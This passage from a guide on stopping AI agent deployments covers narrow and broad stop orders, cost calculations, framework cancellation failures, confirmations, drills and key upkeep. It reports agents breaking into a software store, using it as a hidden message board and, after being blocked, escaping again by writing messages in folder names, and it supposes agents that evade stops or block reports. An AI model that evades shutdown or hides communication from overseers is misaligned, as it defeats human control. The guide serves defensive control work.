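In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad stops in groups of AI agents that passed work to one another. They planted a fault in one agent's output, triggered an alert, and checked whether the fault caused harmful actions afterwards. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had often read its output already. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42 runs but discarded all the healthy work that was at risk.

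Their own method first places broad temporary holds on the routes by which the faulty data could cause harm, then waits until every site has confirmed the holds and sent in its logs. It then works out the narrowest stop that still blocks the harm, and lifts the other holds. The method also prevented harmful actions in all 42 runs and kept a median of 100% of the healthy work.

The method usually took less than a second because the researchers' software records everything each agent reads. Without such a record, clearing one innocent deployment could take the example company hours. The researchers also told the system where the fault began and did not test agents that try to evade a stop.

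A simple calculation shows when it pays to start narrow. As before, a single stop costs $2 million and a group stop $10 million. Let p be the chance that the officer picks the right deployment, w the number of hours before the officer can tell, and D the damage per hour in millions of dollars. Starting narrow costs, on average,

p × 2 + (1 − p) × (10 + w × D)

while releasing the group order at once costs 10. Starting narrow is therefore cheaper when

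w × D < 8 × p / (1 − p)

The table gives the damage per hour below which this is true.

| Chance that the first order is right | If the officer can tell in 10 minutes | If it takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $48 million | $8 million |
| 80% | $192 million | $32 million |

The time needed to check the first order matters as much as the rate of damage. An officer who can see outgoing traffic almost immediately can reasonably try a single order even when the damage is severe. The case for starting with a broad order is stronger when innocent deployments can be cleared quickly. If quick clearing halved the cost of a group stop to $5 million, the $48 million in the table would fall to $18 million.

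A narrow first order suits a fault that stays in one known deployment and has effects the officer can see, such as a customer service system quoting wrong prices. A broad first order is better when agents share credentials or messages, when nobody knows where the harm comes from, or when the harm is irreversible. It is probably also better against agents that watch for attempts to stop them, since a narrow stop could warn the rest.

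OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. Its July stop started with one evaluation and widened over six days. The company later paused a type of training for its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In late August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while the largest planned training run remained on hold.

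### When the order works and the harm continues

If a receiver can't find the system named in an order, it can return an error, so the officer learns immediately that the order doesn't fit. A poor fit is harder to notice when the receiver does exactly what the order requires but the harm continues by another route.

During the Balancer hack in November 2025, the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the funds by a route the freeze did not cover. Anyone who checked only the accounts would have found them frozen as intended, and would have had to trace the funds to discover the gap.

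The harm can also stop and then return. On 5 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents had broken into Artifactory, the software store they were using as a message board. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with the known weaknesses blocked. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through other routes and built a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

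The duty officer should therefore watch for the harm itself and keep watching after it seems to have ended. In the May emergency, that means checking whether customers' files are leaving by any route, not only checking for traffic from the second deployment to the server in the alert.

### Software that keeps acting after a stop

Sometimes the order names the right system, but the software running that system doesn't fully stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used software frameworks for building and running agents. Khan wrote small programs that recorded exactly when an action took effect, then paused them, cancelled them or let them time out. No AI model was involved, so any failure came from the framework.

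In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one set-up in which an action took effect after the framework reported that the run was cancelled. In several, this happened when a tool was running separately from the main program and couldn't be interrupted.

Pausing also failed in all five frameworks that can wait for a person's approval before an action. During the wait, another action in the same step went ahead. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for one of them, LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead, but none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. A pause in LangGraph therefore takes effect only at the end of the current step.

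These programs show that the failures exist but don't measure how common they are. When real AI models ran the unmodified frameworks on tasks Khan had written, actions went ahead despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw could not appear.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured, as long as no action could bypass it. Likewise, a stop order's receiver should not only call the framework's cancel function but also block the deployment's outgoing connections and revoke its credentials, so that an action already under way cannot reach its target.

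### Why silence does not mean success

Even a genuine confirmation may show less than the officer needs to know. The table draws on a comparison by Zhu and Wang.

| Confirmation | What it shows | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The software acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Work already under way could finish |
| A program has ended | That program is no longer running | Jobs it scheduled or passed to other machines could run |
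| The company has revoked a credential | New uses of that credential should fail | Actions already accepted, or credentials made from it, could go through |
| One provider has no work left | Its own part is finished | A message from another provider could start new work |

A report can also be wrong. The Sky order, for example, could have shown borrowing as stopped while the debt cap still allowed it. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require the company to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would then verify this by audit, remote data or inspection. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which an order to erase everything would destroy.

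If no confirmation arrives, the officer should record the result as unknown. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded their system with dozens of sites, logs arrived up to 91 seconds late. The system marked the outcome as indeterminate and lifted no holds early. Harmful actions had continued after the alert in 21 of 22 runs, so a rule that treated a missing confirmation as success would have been wrong in all 21.

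A machine may fail to respond for an innocent reason, such as a broken connection. But an agent that controls the machine could also block its reports, so a machine that doesn't respond deserves more suspicion than one that does.

Sending a broader order may not help, because it would go to the same receiver, which might not respond to that either. The officer should first try another method, such as asking the network team to disconnect the machine or the cloud provider to switch it off. A broader order makes sense if there are signs that other systems are involved.

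For the same reason, the company should not let missing confirmations widen a stop automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could make the company shut itself down by blocking the confirmation of a single order. When the ten-minute timer runs out, the company should ask people to decide whether to widen the stop. It could make an exception for tests and training, where a needless stop does little harm.

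### Withdrawing the order

OpenAI's agents returned the day after evaluations resumed, so the example company should lift a stop gradually. If all five deployments of B are off, it first has to remove whatever the faulty system left behind, including scheduled jobs and stolen credentials. It could then restart one deployment, watch it for a day and restart the others. OpenAI decides separately whether each type of work may resume, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The example company could let the duty officer stop a deployment alone but require two holders to approve the restart, since a hasty restart could undo the stop.

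### What makes an order go out of date

After the emergency, the company still has to keep its other orders usable. Some changes should lead to a review at once instead of at the next six-monthly meeting:

| Event | What could go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or deployment | No single order names it | Sign one before customers can use it |
| A new host | The order names the deployment, but nothing on the new machines accepts the order | Install a receiver and test it |
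| A changed registry or label | A group order covers more or fewer systems than its signers intended | Compare the systems covered before and after, and sign a new order if they differ |
| A departed signer | A former employee still has access to a key | Replace the key or its shares |

The root signers do not need to meet for each new deployment. If they have given the five holders a warrant to stop any single deployment, three holders can sign the order for a new one, which then goes into the safe with the others.

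The departure of one of the five holders is simple to handle. The company can give the current holders new shares, which are points on a new curve that produces the same signing key, and have them destroy their old ones. The departed holder's share is then useless, and existing orders remain valid. If the person who left had access to the root signers' key, the company must replace that key and sign the whole set again. The receivers should accept the new orders before they stop accepting the old ones, to avoid the gap that Sky had when it changed voting tokens.

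### Drills

The company can test its orders on a small fleet of machines that run the same receivers as its customer deployments but serve no customers. These machines should trust a separate test key, so that an order stolen from a drill can't stop a real deployment.

A useful drill includes programs that are hard to stop. One could schedule an action for a minute later, another could start a helper on a different machine, and a third could report that it has stopped while still running. The drill succeeds only if none of their planned actions takes effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs agents, suggests another case, in which someone presses "Allow" on an approval request still on the screen after a stop and the software then carries out the action.

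One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop order works. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a stop test that failed once in ten grouped runs, with no cause found. If an order fails one time in ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten drills have a 35% chance. It takes 29 drills to bring that chance below 5%, so the company should automate the drills.

Drills also have to continue after the first successes. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it is adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls still work. The test fleet can't reveal every such gap because the real machines may differ from it, so the company should also stop each real deployment occasionally, at a time agreed with the customer.

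### Six months of upkeep

Once a month, the company can count how many running deployments its single orders name and how many of those orders would work. The earlier decay formula assumed random replacement, whereas this count uses the changes that actually happened. Here is an invented record for the example company, in which each change happens on the first of the month and nobody repairs anything:

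| Month | Change | Deployments running | Named by a single order | Would stop | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The signers sign the set | 12 | 12 | 12 | None |
| February | The third deployment of C moves to an outside cloud | 12 | 12 | 11 | Install a receiver there |
| March | The fifth deployment of B opens | 13 | 12 | 11 | Sign a single order |
| April | Model D launches | 14 | 12 | 11 | Sign a single order |
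| May | One of the five holders leaves | 14 | 12 | 11 | Replace the shares |
| June | A new deployment replaces the first deployment of A | 14 | 11 | 10 | Sign a single order |

By June, the single orders name 79% of the deployments but would stop only 71%. The difference comes from the February move. The order still has the right name, but no receiver on the new machines accepts it. A drill would reveal this problem, which a check of names alone would miss. May's change doesn't affect coverage, but it leaves a former employee with one of the three shares needed to sign an order.

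Over the six months, the single orders would stop an average of 84% of deployments. Making each repair on the day of the change would keep the figure at 100% and require one new receiver, three new orders and one replacement of shares. The company would then need the generic order less often.

The company also has to make old orders invalid. When the first deployment of A closes, the company should add its order's serial number to each receiver's list of rejected numbers, in case someone later reuses the name. A receiver that is offline won't get the update, so the company should assume it still accepts the old order until it confirms the update. The company can test this in a drill by sending a cancelled order to the test fleet and checking that every receiver refuses it.

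In late June, the root signers meet again. They work from the current inventory instead of January's list and sign single orders for all 14 deployments and a group order for model D. The new orders become valid a few days before 30 June, so the company can test the receivers while the old set still works.
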